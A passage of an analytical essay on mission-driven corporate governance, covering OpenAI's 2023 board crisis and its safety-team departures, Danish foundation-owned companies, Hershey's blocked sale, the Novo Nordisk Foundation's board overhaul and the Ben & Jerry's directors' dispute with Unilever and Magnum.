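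After the dismissal, the board did not explain itself even to the people it most needed to persuade. Nadella testified that he could not get clear answers from the directors about their reasons. He called the affair "amateur city". Murati could have helped, because she had supplied much of the evidence and the staff trusted her, but Toner complained that Murati showed no interest in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had influenced their decision. The directors could hardly publish the evidence without exposing her, so employees had to choose between a chief executive they knew and a vague accusation from people most of them had never worked with.

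The board also came under legal pressure. Fortune (2023) reported that in December 2023 Toner accused OpenAI of using an "intimidation tactic" to get her to bring Altman back. Fried and Reiter's reading of the directors' duties suggests that any threat to sue over investors' losses was weak. Still, a part-time director with no stake in the company might reasonably fear being sued by people with billions of dollars at risk.

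### Nobody was ready to take over

The board needed an interim chief executive who would take over OpenAI on Friday afternoon and still be willing to serve on Monday. According to Toner, Murati had told the directors that she didn't want the role unless they could "legitimize" their decision, but they had been counting on her to do that. Toner said Murati was waiting to see which side would prevail and didn't realize that her own choice would determine the outcome.

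Shear had no following inside OpenAI when he arrived. When Altman asked who the new chief executive was, Murati texted that it was a "rando twitch guy". A merger with Anthropic would have given OpenAI leaders who knew the technology and many of the people. But it would have put the staff under a competitor, and it would have looked terrible because Toner, a board member, had just praised Anthropic in print and had once worked at Open Philanthropy, which had close ties to Anthropic's leaders.

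### Would a better-prepared board have won?

Sutskever blamed poor execution. He testified that the board had rushed because it was inexperienced, and that he had expected employees not to feel strongly either way. If he is right, a board could remove a chief executive by recruiting a committed successor, checking its evidence with several witnesses and briefing Microsoft before acting. Murati's behaviour is the best evidence for this view. If she had told the staff on Friday why she supported the decision, many of them would probably have waited before signing anything.

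But preparation takes time and requires telling more people, any of whom might tell the chief executive. If each person had a 5% chance of leaking the plan, telling ten people would give a 40% chance that Altman found out. The directors also feared losing their narrow majority. Some of what looks like incompetence resulted from their efforts to keep the plan secret.

The Harvard Law Review chapter attributes the failure to OpenAI's structure. On this view, better preparation would only have delayed the board's defeat, because staff paid in equity and Microsoft, a supplier that could hire them, would have resisted any board that threatened their profits. The speed of Microsoft's response supports this. But staff paid in equity at other companies regularly stay when their chief executive is replaced. They need confidence that their shares will keep their value, and a well-regarded successor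 at OpenAI might have provided it by promising the same products on the same schedule.

The directors may also have had a weak case. If so, publishing their evidence would have worsened their position, and only stronger evidence, such as proof that Altman had hidden a dangerous test result, would have saved them. The second-hand material in Sutskever's memo supports this view, as does WilmerHale's finding that Altman's conduct did not require dismissal. Later testimony counts against it. Murati said under oath in 2026 that Altman had told one person one thing and another person "completely the opposite", according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026). Sutskever, Toner and McCauley also described dishonesty. But the four had influenced one another's views in 2023, so their accounts are not independent.

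In the trial, an advisory jury sided with OpenAI and the judge dismissed Musk's claims, KTVU's *Live updates* reported. Those claims were about whether OpenAI had betrayed its founding mission, so the court did not have to decide whether the directors had good grounds to dismiss Altman.

The board probably lost the staff's support because it handled the removal poorly, and OpenAI's structure meant the removal could not succeed without that support. With Murati's open backing and a few verified examples to support their case, the directors might well have replaced Altman with someone equally keen to ship products. Slowing the company down would have been much harder, because any successor who tried would have threatened the value of the staff's shares, and Microsoft would still have had the money, chips and legal rights to hire the staff away.

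### Safety staff and safety rules afterwards

Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded a company called Safe Superintelligence. He and Jan Leike had led the Superalignment team, which OpenAI created in 2023 to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Leike resigned the same week and wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". OpenAI then dissolved the team. It had promised the team a fifth of the computing power it had secured by mid-2023, but people familiar with the work told Fortune that the team never received close to that much. That October, OpenAI also disbanded a group that advised on its readiness for AGI.

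Fried and Reiter see these losses as a sign that the directors did too much and may have left OpenAI less safe. They count Murati, who left in September 2024 to start her own company, among the more safety-minded departures, but her own documents suggest otherwise. In 2022 she complained to Altman about constant panic and changing priorities, and told him that "doing what the users want is not in the DNA of OpenAI". Sutskever testified that he left because he had a big new vision better suited to a new company. Leike's complaint was explicitly about safety, but he might have made it even if the board had never acted.

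The formal rules became stricter. In December 2023 OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework, which let the board reverse management's decisions about releasing risky models. The new board also set up a whistleblower hotline and tightened the conflict-of-interest policy. In May 2024 it created a Safety and Security Committee with Altman as a member. He left the committee that September, when OpenAI made it independent of management and gave it the power to delay releases.

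The November crisis may have sped up some of these changes, but it can't explain all of them. OpenAI had announced its preparedness team three weeks before the dismissal and said the team would write a policy of this kind. OpenAI could also loosen the rules later, and in April 2025 it revised the framework to say that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

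## Do foundations steer the companies they own?

OpenAI's nonprofit had controlled a business for less than five years when its directors tried to replace the chief executive. Foundations in Northern Europe have far more experience. The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewery Carlsberg since 1882. *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms* (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018) reports that foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies and 70% of the value of its stock market. Denmark is therefore a good place to look for evidence of whether foundations can make companies put a purpose ahead of profit.

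### A company whose owner has no owners

In a foundation-owned company, a nonprofit foundation with no owners holds the controlling votes. This arrangement usually begins when a founder near the end of a career wants neither to sell the business nor to leave it to heirs. The founder gives a controlling stake to a new foundation, writes its charter and picks its first board. In Denmark this gift is irrevocable. The foundation's directors then generally choose their own successors, though some charters reserve a seat for the founder's family or let an outside body appoint directors. For example, the Royal Danish Academy of Sciences appoints the whole board of the Carlsberg Foundation.

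The foundation holds a majority of the votes, so it chooses the company's board. Nobody can vote out the foundation's own directors, and nobody can buy the company without their consent. Foundation directors also have little money at stake. Hansmann and Thomsen found that they earn about $13,000 a year on average, a third of what directors of listed Danish companies earn, and receive no share options. Their average age is 64, so few are likely to be trying to impress a future employer.

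A Danish government authority checks that the foundations obey the law and their charters, but it cannot interfere in business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, which do not include running a company badly. Hansmann and Thomsen knew of one recent case of such a replacement, at a foundation that someone had set up to escape creditors. Private citizens generally have no right to sue.

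In the United States, state attorneys general supervise charities and can take them to court. Foundation-owned companies are rare there because a 1969 tax law stopped private foundations from owning more than 20% of the voting shares in a business. The chocolate maker Hershey is the best-known one that remains. The law does not cover every kind of nonprofit, and many American hospital groups have a structure similar to foundation ownership.

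Whether a foundation will restrain its company depends heavily on its charter. Danish law does not require these foundations to have a charitable purpose. The Hempel Foundation, which owns a paint company, has a typical charter. It requires the directors to first secure the company's future on a sound business basis and then give money to good causes, so a director who follows it will not sacrifice the company for those causes.

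### Who gets the votes and who gets the money

By its own account, the Novo Nordisk Foundation has 77% of the votes in the drug maker Novo Nordisk, although it owns only a little over a quarter of the shares. It can do this because its shares carry extra votes. If a foundation owns a fraction *s* of the shares, and each of these has *k* votes where an ordinary share has one, its portion of the votes is

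*k·s* / (*k·s* + 1 − *s*)

A foundation that owns a quarter of the shares, with ten votes per share, holds 77% of the votes (2.5/3.25) if all other shares carry one vote each. Outside investors can supply most of the capital and still be outvoted.

Bosch, the German engineering group, separates ownership from control more sharply. Fried and Reiter report that a charitable foundation owns about 94% of the capital but has no control rights. A separate industrial trust has 93% of the votes, and the founder's descendants have the other 7%. The foundation spends its dividends on the founder's causes.

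The outdoor clothing company Patagonia adopted a similar structure in 2022. Its founder, Yvon Chouinard, and his family gave all the voting shares to a trust that protects the company's purpose, and all the non-voting shares to a nonprofit that spends the profits on environmental causes. The family still guides the trust, the nonprofit and the company. Neither Bosch nor Patagonia has outside investors who could complain about a decision that costs money.

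Patagonia is an often-cited example of steward-ownership, in which people bound to a company's purpose keep voting control and there are limits on what anyone can take out of the company. Smaller companies can do this without setting up their own foundation. The Purpose Foundation, based in Switzerland, will hold a golden share in them, which carries a veto but has little or no economic value. Usually, the people who run the company hold 99% of the votes and must pass them on to their successors when they leave. The Purpose Foundation holds the remaining 1% and can block a sale of the company or a change to the rules that keep it steward-owned. Ecosia, a German search engine that spends its profits on planting trees, adopted this structure in 2018.

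A golden share of this kind is a more durable form of reserved matter. It would stop the founders of an AI company from selling it to a careless buyer, but it would stop them from releasing a dangerous model only if its terms covered releases.

| Company | Who gets the profits | Who controls the votes | Outside investors? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Novo Nordisk | Foundation, about a quarter; other shareholders the rest | Foundation, 77% | Yes |
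| Hershey | School trust and other shareholders | School trust, about 80% | Yes |
| Bosch | Charitable foundation, about 94% | Industrial trust, 93% | No |
| Patagonia | Environmental nonprofit | Purpose trust | No |
| Ecosia | Tree planting and other environmental work | People in the company, 99%; Purpose Foundation has a veto | No |

### Steady companies with little debt

Danish data mostly contradict the standard economic theory that foundation-owned companies will be inefficient. The theory's reasoning is that a foundation's directors gain nothing when the company does well and keep their seats when it does badly. Thomsen (1996), in *Foundation Ownership and Economic Performance*, studied the 300 largest Danish companies from 1982 to 1992 and found that the foundation-owned ones performed slightly better than the rest. Hansmann and Thomsen summarise later Danish studies in which foundation-owned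 companies earn about as much as others and have steadier profits. *Foundation Ownership and Firm Performance* (2023), a review of research from several European countries and the United States, also concludes that the model is financially sustainable, but that it needs a climate of good governance that "cannot be taken for granted".

These comparisons have known flaws. Foreign companies often buy the most profitable Danish firms, which then leave the stock exchange and drop out of the data. Foundations usually refuse to sell, so their best companies stay in the data and make foundation ownership look better than it is. Foundation-owned companies may also be short of capital and invest only in their best projects, which raises their average return but leaves good projects undone. Among smaller companies, the foundation-owned ones tend to do worse than others, and only the larger ones do better.

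The findings on behaviour are more consistent. Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues found in *Industrial Foundations as Long-Term Owners* that Danish foundation-owned companies seldom change owners, replace their managers less often, borrow less and survive longer than other companies. Advocates of steward-ownership often say that such companies are six times as likely to survive for 40 years. Some of that advantage is almost automatic, because many companies disappear when someone buys them, and a foundation can prevent this by refusing to sell, even if it manages the company no better.

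The typical foundation-owned company pays for its growth out of profits, and in Hansmann and Thomsen's sample, equity financed about half of the average company's assets. Low borrowing is a strength in a brewery, but a frontier AI company would find it hard to reproduce. A foundation could keep control of a company that needs as much outside money as Anthropic only if the foundation's shares carried extra votes, as at Novo Nordisk, or a special right to appoint directors.

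German evidence suggests that workers benefit somewhat from foundation ownership. Draheim and Franke (2017), in *Foundation owned firms*, found that foundation-owned companies in Germany are more labour-intensive than similar companies with other owners. They reason that where there are no private owners to claim the profits, other groups may have more say. This offers AI safety advocates only limited reassurance, because the wider public, which would bear much of the risk from a dangerous AI system, lacks the influence workers have from being at the company every day and being able to quit.

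### Do founders only give away strong companies?

Few people set up a permanent foundation to own a failing business, so today's foundation-owned companies might be doing well because they were unusually good when their founders gave them away.

Hansmann and Thomsen think this is implausible. Foundations had owned the companies in their sample for a median of more than 50 years, and an initial advantage should have worn off in that time if the structure were bad. This answer is reasonable but incomplete. They drew their sample from foundations that controlled a company above a certain size in 2006, so it could not include companies that a foundation had ruined by 1990. Survivorship bias may therefore have replaced part of the original selection bias.

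Some Danish foundations that own companies were not created by successful founders. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become companies owned by foundations. Seventeen did, and only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and critics partly blamed the foundations' directors for not monitoring the banks.

Hansmann and Thomsen suggest that the banks lacked a founder whom the directors could look up to. In their view, a foundation's directors work hard for little money because they see themselves as heirs to the person who built the company, and many directors describe their job this way. The banks' record fits this theory, but it also fits the simpler theory that foundations do well when they are given a good company. The law made things worse by requiring most of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well, so they were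 supervising themselves.

If these foundations work because of loyalty to a founder, that loyalty will not help much with AI safety. Carlsberg's founder wanted the brewery to flourish, but the OpenAI Foundation's directors may have to hold back the company their predecessors built.

### How far apart should the two boards be?

Some Danish foundations are barely separate from their companies. The same people sit on both boards, in the same building, and only announce from time to time that they are now acting as the foundation. Other foundations have separate directors, their own staff and an office elsewhere. Hansmann and Thomsen used data on 110 foundation-owned companies from 2003 to 2008 to study whether this separation helps.

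They gave each company a point for each of the following:

- no more than two people sit on both boards
- the company has outside shareholders whose shares are not listed
- the company has listed shares
- the foundation owns more than one company
- the foundation has a separate address
- its charter includes a general charitable purpose

A company cannot score on both the second and the third, so the maximum is five. Each extra point was associated with a 1.1 percentage point higher return on assets, after controlling for size, age, industry and year. This is a large difference, given that the average return was 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, compared with 3.8% for those that shared more.

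Returns were higher where the boards overlapped a little than where they were completely separate. They were highest when up to a quarter of the foundation's directors, usually one or two people, also sat on the company's board. This fits Aghion and Tirole's theory that an overseer needs information to have any real authority. One or two shared directors can tell the foundation what is happening in the company without making the foundation's board a copy of the company's. Most foundations were far from this arrangement, and at 39% of the companies the overlap was complete.

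Profit might lead to distance rather than the reverse, because profitable companies can better afford separate offices and extra directors. Hansmann and Thomsen checked this by scoring distance at 84 of the companies as of 1998. Those scores predicted profits in 2003 to 2008, while 1998 profits did not predict later profits and were, if anything, lower at the companies that later scored well. This is decent evidence that distance came first, although it can't rule out a third factor, such as a sensible founder who both built a good company and designed a good foundation. A stricter test, which compared each company only with itself over time, found no effect, but the scores changed so little in five years that it could hardly have detected one.

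The study is careful, but it measures only how well foundations look after profits. A separate board with one or two well-informed members is probably a good design for overseeing safety too, since it would face the same problem of getting honest information from management, but nobody has tested this.

### Hershey's trustees try to sell

Milton Hershey left control of his chocolate company to a trust that supports a school for children from poor families. Fried and Reiter stress that the trustees' only legal duty is to keep the school funded. The trustees hold about 80% of the company's votes and appoint all its directors. A director who gave up profits for another cause would be working against the trust.

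In July 2002 the trustees announced that they wanted to sell the company. More than half of the school's wealth was in Hershey shares, and they thought it safer to diversify. *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control* (2008), by the law professors Jonathan Klick and Robert Sitkoff, reconstructs what happened next. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30. People in the town of Hershey protested because they feared for their jobs. Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, won a preliminary injunction against the sale. The trustees then rejected a $12.5 billion offer from the chewing gum maker Wrigley and abandoned the sale, and the shares fell to $65.

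Klick and Sitkoff estimate that blocking the sale cost shareholders about $2.7 billion, including roughly $850 million for the trust itself. They conclude that the attorney general hurt the children he was supposed to protect. Hansmann and Thomsen are not persuaded, because Klick and Sitkoff looked at only a few days at one company, and over the four years around the event Hershey's shares did much better than both its industry and the American market. Both can be right, since Hershey may have been a well-run company that Wrigley was still willing to overpay for.

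The trustees wanted to take the money, and on a narrow reading of the trust's purpose they were probably obliged to consider it. An elected official stopped them for the sake of a town that the trust did not exist to serve. Pennsylvania's legislature then supported him by passing a law that requires trustees in this position to consider the local economy before they sell control.

A public supervisor can change what a foundation does with its company, even on a matter worth billions. But Fisher was responding to voters whose jobs were at risk, two months before an election. An attorney general who wanted to stop the release of an AI model would have to act on a risk that most voters could not see, and might have to oppose a large local employer. Fisher also only had to block a sale, which a court can do much more easily than it can tell a company how to test its products.

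### Novo Nordisk's owner replaces the board

The Novo Nordisk Foundation intervened in its company on its own initiative, and it won completely. By 2025 Novo Nordisk, which makes the weight-loss drug Wegovy, was losing ground to the American company Eli Lilly and to pharmacies selling cheap copies. Mike Doustdar became chief executive in August, and in September the company announced that it would cut 9,000 jobs.

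The Foundation's chair, Lars Rebien Sørensen, blamed the board for being "too slow in recognizing" how the market for obesity drugs was changing, BioPharma Dive reported. He called the outcome a huge failure. Sørensen had run the company from 2000 to 2016.

The board and the Foundation discussed replacing some of the directors but could not agree. The board offered to add a few people with new skills and otherwise keep its members, while the Foundation wanted a much bigger change. On October 21, 2025, the board gave in and called a special shareholders' meeting. In the announcement by Novo Nordisk (2025), the board's chair, Helge Lund, said the directors had taken into account the Foundation's "control of the majority of votes". Lund, the vice chair and the other five independent directors said they would not stand again. The Novo Nordisk Foundation (2025) published its own list of candidates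 the same day, with Sørensen as chair for two or three years.

Other shareholders could object to the new directors but not block them. Even if all of them had voted no, the Foundation would have won by more than three to one. Norway's sovereign wealth fund manager abstained, and CalSTRS, the pension fund for California's teachers, voted against the new directors, according to Particle.news' *Novo Nordisk Foundation Installs Lars Rebien Sørensen as Chair After Shareholder Vote*. On November 14, seven directors left and four new ones joined. Only two of the five shareholder-elected directors then on the board counted as independent, according to Novo Nordisk's *Corporate governance*.

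This is much better evidence of influence than anything in the record of DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic's early backers. The old board had stated its plan, the Foundation wanted something else, and the board said publicly that it was yielding because of the votes.

The Foundation succeeded where OpenAI's directors had failed two years earlier partly because it had its replacements ready, led by a man who had run the company for 16 years. It also gave its reasons at once. Most importantly, it sided with the chief executive and his plan to restore growth. Staff with shares had no reason to fear the change, and no other company was waiting to hire them away, as Microsoft had been at OpenAI. But the Foundation's power depended partly on everybody wanting roughly the same thing, and it would probably have met more resistance if it had planned to sell less Wegovy.

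In March 2026 the annual meeting re-elected Sørensen and added three more directors, according to Novo Nordisk (2026). The workforce had shrunk from about 78,400 in August 2025 to 68,800. Jeppesen and Vestergaard (2026) report in *Otte udskiftninger på to år* that the finance chief, who was leaving after 27 years, was the eighth member of the top management team to leave or announce a departure since the spring of 2025. Foundation-owned companies may replace their managers less often on average, but Novo Nordisk was willing to replace its own.

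Business had improved by then. Morningstar's *Novo Nordisk Lifts Outlook as Rollout of Wegovy Weight-Loss Pill Continues* (2026) reported that on November 4, 2026, the company forecast sales and operating profit for the year between 2% lower and 2% higher, after earlier warning of a fall of up to 6%. Its shares rose 4.5%. The new directors can take only some of the credit, because much of the improvement came from a weight-loss pill that must have been in trials for years before they arrived.

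An obvious weakness of the new arrangement is that Sørensen chairs both Novo Nordisk and the foundation that is supposed to hold it to account. He told shareholders that he would look after all their interests, and he may well do so. But if his strategy fails, he is the person with the power to replace himself as the company's chair. Hansmann and Thomsen found that one or two shared directors do no harm, but that offers little reassurance here because they counted shared directors without considering which ones were in charge.

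### Which foundations have given up profit?

The Novo Nordisk Foundation has four official aims: to give its companies a stable basis, to support medical research, to support diabetes research at Danish hospitals, and to support other scientific, humanitarian and social purposes. Fried and Reiter argue that it achieves the first simply by keeping control, and that the other three depend on Novo Nordisk continuing to make money. Selling obesity drugs more cheaply would help many patients, but none of the four aims requires it. The Foundation finally used its power because the company had sold too little.

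Most research on foundation-owned companies is about profitability, longevity and stability. It shows that a foundation, which has no owners of its own, can keep a large company for generations and oversee it competently. It provides very little evidence on whether a foundation would make its company poorer to serve the foundation's purpose, because few foundations have a purpose that would require this.

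IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* appears to bear on the question more directly. It describes a comparison of companies in 28 countries in which the foundation-owned ones scored about eight percentage points higher on environmental, social and governance measures while remaining financially competitive. But this means the higher scores did not cost them much, and such ratings often reward good policies and thorough reporting as much as hard choices.

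Clear cases of owners giving up profit for a mission are hard to find. The oldest may be at the German optics company Zeiss. In 1896 Ernst Abbe, who had given the company to a foundation, wrote a statute for it that promised workers paid holidays and pensions and capped top managers' pay at about ten times that of an average worker. This was expensive by the standards of the time, though it probably also helped Zeiss keep its skilled craftsmen. The Scott Trust, which owns the British newspaper the Guardian, has for years used its other investments to cover the paper's losses. It could do so because it exists to keep the Guardian going and has no outside shareholders. Patagonia's profits go to environmental causes, but the company still sells as many jackets as its principles allow.

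Hershey is the only one of these cases where outside investors lost a great deal of money, and there the trustees had to be taken to court. That leaves no clear case of a foundation freely choosing to make a company with outside investors give up a large profit for the public good, though some may have done so without outsiders noticing. Fried and Reiter searched for companies whose guardians had, from the start, a mission that conflicted sharply with investors' interests, and found only three: OpenAI, Anthropic and an ice cream company.

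## What happened when mission directors overrode the owner of Ben and Jerry's?

Ben Cohen and Jerry Greenfield founded the ice cream maker Ben & Jerry's in Vermont in 1978 and used it to campaign for progressive causes. The company's share price halved between 1993 and 1999, which attracted buyers. Cohen and a group of investors offered $38 a share to take the company private, but in April 2000 the board accepted $43.60 from the consumer goods group Unilever. The board had insisted that any buyer accept independent directors to protect the company's social mission, according to *Preserving Social Mission in Corporate Demergers* (van den Hoek, 2025), a study by a New York University law student.

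### The bargain of 2000

Unilever became the only shareholder of Ben and Jerry's but could not control its board. It filled two of the 11 seats, one of them with the chief executive. The other nine went to independent directors, who chose their own successors. An independent director could be removed only if a majority of the nine requested it.

These directors had "primary responsibility" for the social mission and the integrity of the brand. They could stop the chief executive from licensing the trademark in ways they reasonably judged inconsistent with that integrity, and they decided where the company's charitable donations went. Unilever kept control of finance, operations and anything else the agreement did not give the board. It also appointed the chief executive, who directed all the staff.

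The agreement let the social mission evolve as long as it stayed consistent with its history, and the charter described it as progressive but "nonpartisan". The two sides also promised to develop measures of social performance and to try to make them rise faster than sales. But as van den Hoek points out, the agreement gave them no guidance on resolving conflicts. Deciding whether to sell ice cream in a disputed territory involves operations, licensing and the social mission.

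The directors and the owner kept their disagreements private for about twenty years, although the directors sometimes considered suing. Much of the company's activism was cheap and probably good for sales. In 2017, for instance, it stopped selling two scoops of the same flavour in Australia to protest against the country's refusal to legalise same-sex marriage.

A more serious dispute arose in 2008, when the chief executive proposed closing a plant in Waterbury, Vermont. The directors objected that this would devastate the local economy, and Unilever dropped the plan. If it happened that way, this is a clear case of influence, but the account comes from a lawsuit that the directors later filed against Unilever.

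### The fight over the Israeli licence

Avi Zinger had made and sold Ben & Jerry's under licence since the late 1980s, in Israel and in the Israeli-occupied West Bank. In 2019 the independent directors, chaired by Anuradha Mittal, began examining the human rights implications of the West Bank sales. They decided unanimously that the sales were inconsistent with the brand's integrity. Zinger could not easily stop selling there, because Israeli law forbids a company to sell in some places while refusing to sell in others.

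On July 19, 2021, Ben & Jerry's announced that it would not renew Zinger's licence when it expired at the end of 2022, but that it would stay in Israel "through a different arrangement". Fried and Reiter report that the chief executive, whose staff ran the website, included the commitment to stay against the directors' wishes. The directors had formal authority over the brand, but they had to go to NBC to say that this was not their position.

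Zinger sued. In June 2022, when his license had six months left, Unilever settled by giving him ownership of the business in Israel and the West Bank, which he could run permanently under the brand's Hebrew and Arabic names.

The directors sued Unilever that July and settled in December. Unilever promised two payments of $2.5 million for human rights groups, which Mittal would choose with Unilever's consent. In 2023 it added $2 million a year, for at least ten years, to buy almonds from Palestinian farmers or otherwise support them. Unilever then rejected the groups Mittal chose, and an arbitrator found its first refusal reasonable. In November 2024 the directors sued again, accusing Unilever of withholding money and blocking public statements about Israel and Gaza. They later also accused it of suppressing criticism of Donald Trump. Unilever denied censoring the company.

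### How the owner got rid of the directors

Unilever put increasing pressure on Ben & Jerry's in 2025. The chief executive, who supported the company's activism, left that year. The directors say Unilever forced him out, while Unilever says he resigned. In June Unilever cut off funding to the Ben & Jerry's Foundation, which had been about $5 million a year, because the trustees had "continued to resist basic oversight". Greenfield quit in protest in September. In December Unilever spun off its ice cream brands into a new listed company, Magnum.

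Magnum had no right to dismiss the independent directors, so it changed the rules on who could serve. It amended the bylaws to impose a nine-year term limit that counted years already served, which disqualified Mittal and two others. It also required directors to sign its code of conduct, and the remaining independent directors resigned rather than sign. By late January 2026, only Magnum's two appointees were left.

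On August 21, 2026, a federal judge dismissed seven of the former directors' ten claims and part of an eighth (Stempel, 2026, *Judge narrows Ben & Jerry's lawsuit accusing Unilever of silencing social activism*). The judge held that the 2000 agreement did not let the directors or the foundation sue on the company's behalf, even over the removal of directors. They can still challenge the new eligibility rules and claim missed payments. The agreement entitled Ben & Jerry's to a court order against breaches, but that right is of little use if the owner appoints the company's management and the directors cannot sue on its behalf.

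Five days after the ruling, Ben & Jerry's named three new independent directors. Their backgrounds include civil rights, environmental justice and free speech (Mirza, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s adds three board members to boost social mission*). Cohen said the company had appointed them improperly, while a spokeswoman said the appointments followed the merger agreement (Wells-Spackman, 2026, *Ben & Jerry’s legacy hits bumpy patch with latest turn*).

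In September Magnum filed counterclaims against Mittal, accusing her of abusive conduct, of appointing friends to the board, and of channelling about $350,000 from the foundation to a nonprofit she had founded, according to Claims Journal's *Magnum Says Ben & Jerry's Chair Fostered Toxic Culture* (2026). Her lawyers called this a campaign of intimidation over her advocacy for Palestinian rights, and she is suing for defamation. No court has ruled on either side's accusations.

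The Ben & Jerry's Foundation says it will close by the end of 2026 because Magnum cut its funding. Magnum calls this a "mischaracterization", Brady (2026) reports in *The CEO running Ben & Jerry's while its cofounder campaigns*. In July, Magnum had said it was "firmly committed" to funding the foundation, Harvey (2026) reports in *Ben & Jerry's Foundation says operations at risk unless funding restored*.

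Customers don't seem to mind. Magnum says the brand's sales grew by more than 9% in the third quarter of 2026, and its annual revenue exceeds $1 billion. Ben & Jerry's still supports refugees in Britain, and its new chief executive, Jochanan Senf, has spoken publicly about democracy and the midterm elections, but management now has much more say over how far the activism goes. Cohen accuses Magnum of destroying the brand by stopping it from criticising Trump, according to The Straits Times' *Ben & Jerry’s co-founder says brand being ‘destroyed’ by Magnum* (2026).

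### What did the dispute cost Unilever?

Fried and Reiter report several kinds of cost, but only some of them clearly resulted from the dispute.

| Reported cost | Size | Due to the dispute? |
|---|---|---|
| Fall in Unilever's market value, July 2021 | Almost $10 billion | Unclear; weak results came out at about the same time |
| Share sales by state pension funds | At least six states; New York's fund held $111 million | Yes, but the loss to Unilever was probably small |
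| Promises to the directors in settlement | $5 million for human rights groups; at least $20 million for almond farmers | Yes |
| Lawsuits and investigations in two countries | Not public | Yes |
| Departure of Unilever's chief executive | Not measurable | In part, at most |
| Separation of the ice cream business | Not public | Possibly in part |

The largest figure, a possible $9 billion loss in Unilever's market value, is the least reliable. It is based on a 6% fall from about $150 billion. Fried and Reiter cite a news article for the 6% fall, but the article appeared three days after the licence announcement, and its headline attributed the fall to rising commodity prices. The boycott may have contributed, but nobody has separated its effect from that of commodity prices.

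More than 30 American states had laws against investing in or doing business with companies that boycott Israel, so the share sales were a direct result of the announcement. But the $111 million in shares that New York sold was less than a tenth of one percent of Unilever's value, and other investors could easily buy them. Research on divestment suggests that sales on this scale hardly affect a company's cost of capital.

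Alan Jope, Unilever's chief executive, announced in September 2022 that he would retire. The activist investor Nelson Peltz had urged him to end the boycott and had joined Unilever's board that July. But Jope had also tried and failed to buy the consumer health business of the drug maker GSK, and a prominent shareholder had complained about Unilever's performance.

Unilever said it separated its ice cream business to win back shareholders' confidence. Fried and Reiter think it may also have wanted to be free of the Ben & Jerry's directors. That may have been a welcome side effect, but it would be an odd main reason for giving up a division that also included Magnum, Breyers and Wall's.

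The measurable costs clearly due to the dispute therefore come to about $25 million over a decade, plus legal fees. Unilever lost no money to a withdrawal from the West Bank, because sales there never stopped. The costs came from the fight over the boycott, and apart from the settlement they did very little for the mission.

### Can guardians do too much?

Fried and Reiter use the case to argue generally against mission guardians whom investors cannot remove. A company can reward managers for raising profits, but benefiting humanity is too open-ended a goal for a bonus scheme. Guardians therefore have no financial incentive to pursue the mission well, and they answer to no one if they pursue it badly. They might misjudge their own power, or care more about taking a stand than about succeeding.

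Such guardians may both harm investors and defeat their own purpose, which Fried and Reiter call "double trouble". They think this happened at Ben & Jerry's, where directors who wanted to end sales in the West Bank instead made them permanent. They see the same pattern at OpenAI, where Sam Altman returned in 2023 and several safety-minded researchers eventually left. They doubt that directors chosen by investors would have caused either crisis. They expect few companies to install guardians again without something like Anthropic's kill switch, which lets investors remove the guardians.

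The sample is tiny. Leaving out Ben & Jerry's after 2021, the three companies have had a combined total of about 32 years under guardians, with two breakdowns. If breakdowns happen at a constant rate, that record is statistically compatible with anything from one every four years to one every 130 years. It also leaves out any successes that happened in private. The dispute over the Waterbury factory, for example, was private until the directors went to court.

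Fried discloses past work as an expert witness in a private arbitration related to the conflict. The paper is unsympathetic to the directors and calls Mittal an "anti-Israel Board chair". It argues that they exceeded their mandate because the historical mission concerned matters such as sustainability, philanthropy and opposing growth hormones in milk. But the mission statement in the 2000 agreement, which van den Hoek quotes, also covers injustice in "international communities" and nonviolent ways to achieve peace. The directors had a reasonable case that the West Bank fell within it, though their position is harder to defend as nonpartisan.

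Whether the directors achieved the opposite of what they wanted depends on what would have happened if they had done nothing. Zinger had been selling the ice cream for more than thirty years, and his licence would probably have been renewed and the sales would have continued. The directors' decision turned his renewable licence into permanent ownership, which was a modest setback for them.

The directors' later losses were much greater. By the end of 2026 they had lost their seats, and their foundation was preparing to close. If Unilever's successor proposed closing another factory, none of the people who had fought for Waterbury's successor boards would be there to object. This supports Fried and Reiter's argument better than the ice cream sales do, although much of it happened after they wrote.

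### Or do they do too little?

Most critics of mission guardians worry about the opposite, that guardians will give in to people who want profit. Roberto Tallarita argued in the Harvard Business Review in 2023 that even creative governance structures would struggle to restrain the profit motive at companies that need so much investment. The Harvard Law Review chapter on amoral drift also describes pressure from staff paid in shares, and other scholars point to founders whom the company cannot do without. In a passage that Fried and Reiter quote, Ronit Levine Schnur and Moran Ofir call the influence of public-interest directors "largely symbolic" because such directors usually lack shareholder backing or financial leverage.

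The Ben & Jerry's directors fought Unilever, one of the world's largest consumer goods companies, for more than four years without giving in. Their staff did not force them to back down, as OpenAI's staff did with its directors. Van den Hoek cites a Forbes report that employees walked out in protest against Unilever when the chief executive left in 2025. These employees had no multimillion-dollar shareholdings to protect, and Unilever had no need to win them over.

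But the critics are right that money and management matter. Unilever controlled the chief executive, the contracts and the foundation's funding, and it used all three. The directors tried to do a lot but achieved little, so the case supports both criticisms. The "too little" criticism is hard to disprove, because its supporters can say that the company has worn down any guardians who stay quiet, and that those who act and lose only ever had symbolic power.

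Van den Hoek is more favourable to the structure. The study finds that the board's control over its own membership was "surprisingly resilient" and protected the mission far better than Unilever's contractual promises did. It still concludes that selling the company was the decisive mistake. The study appeared in spring 2025, before Magnum used the bylaws to remove the directors, so its praise for the board's resilience now looks premature. Even so, the board lasted 25 years under an owner that had increasingly good reasons to want it gone. A founder designing a similar board today should put the eligibility rules for directors somewhere the owner cannot change them alone, and give the directors an explicit right to sue.

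### What would count as success?

A guardian exists to make a company do things that cost it money, so a loss to investors does not by itself mean the arrangement has failed. Fried and Reiter accept this, writing that if guardians harm investors but advance the mission, one might say the arrangement "worked as intended".

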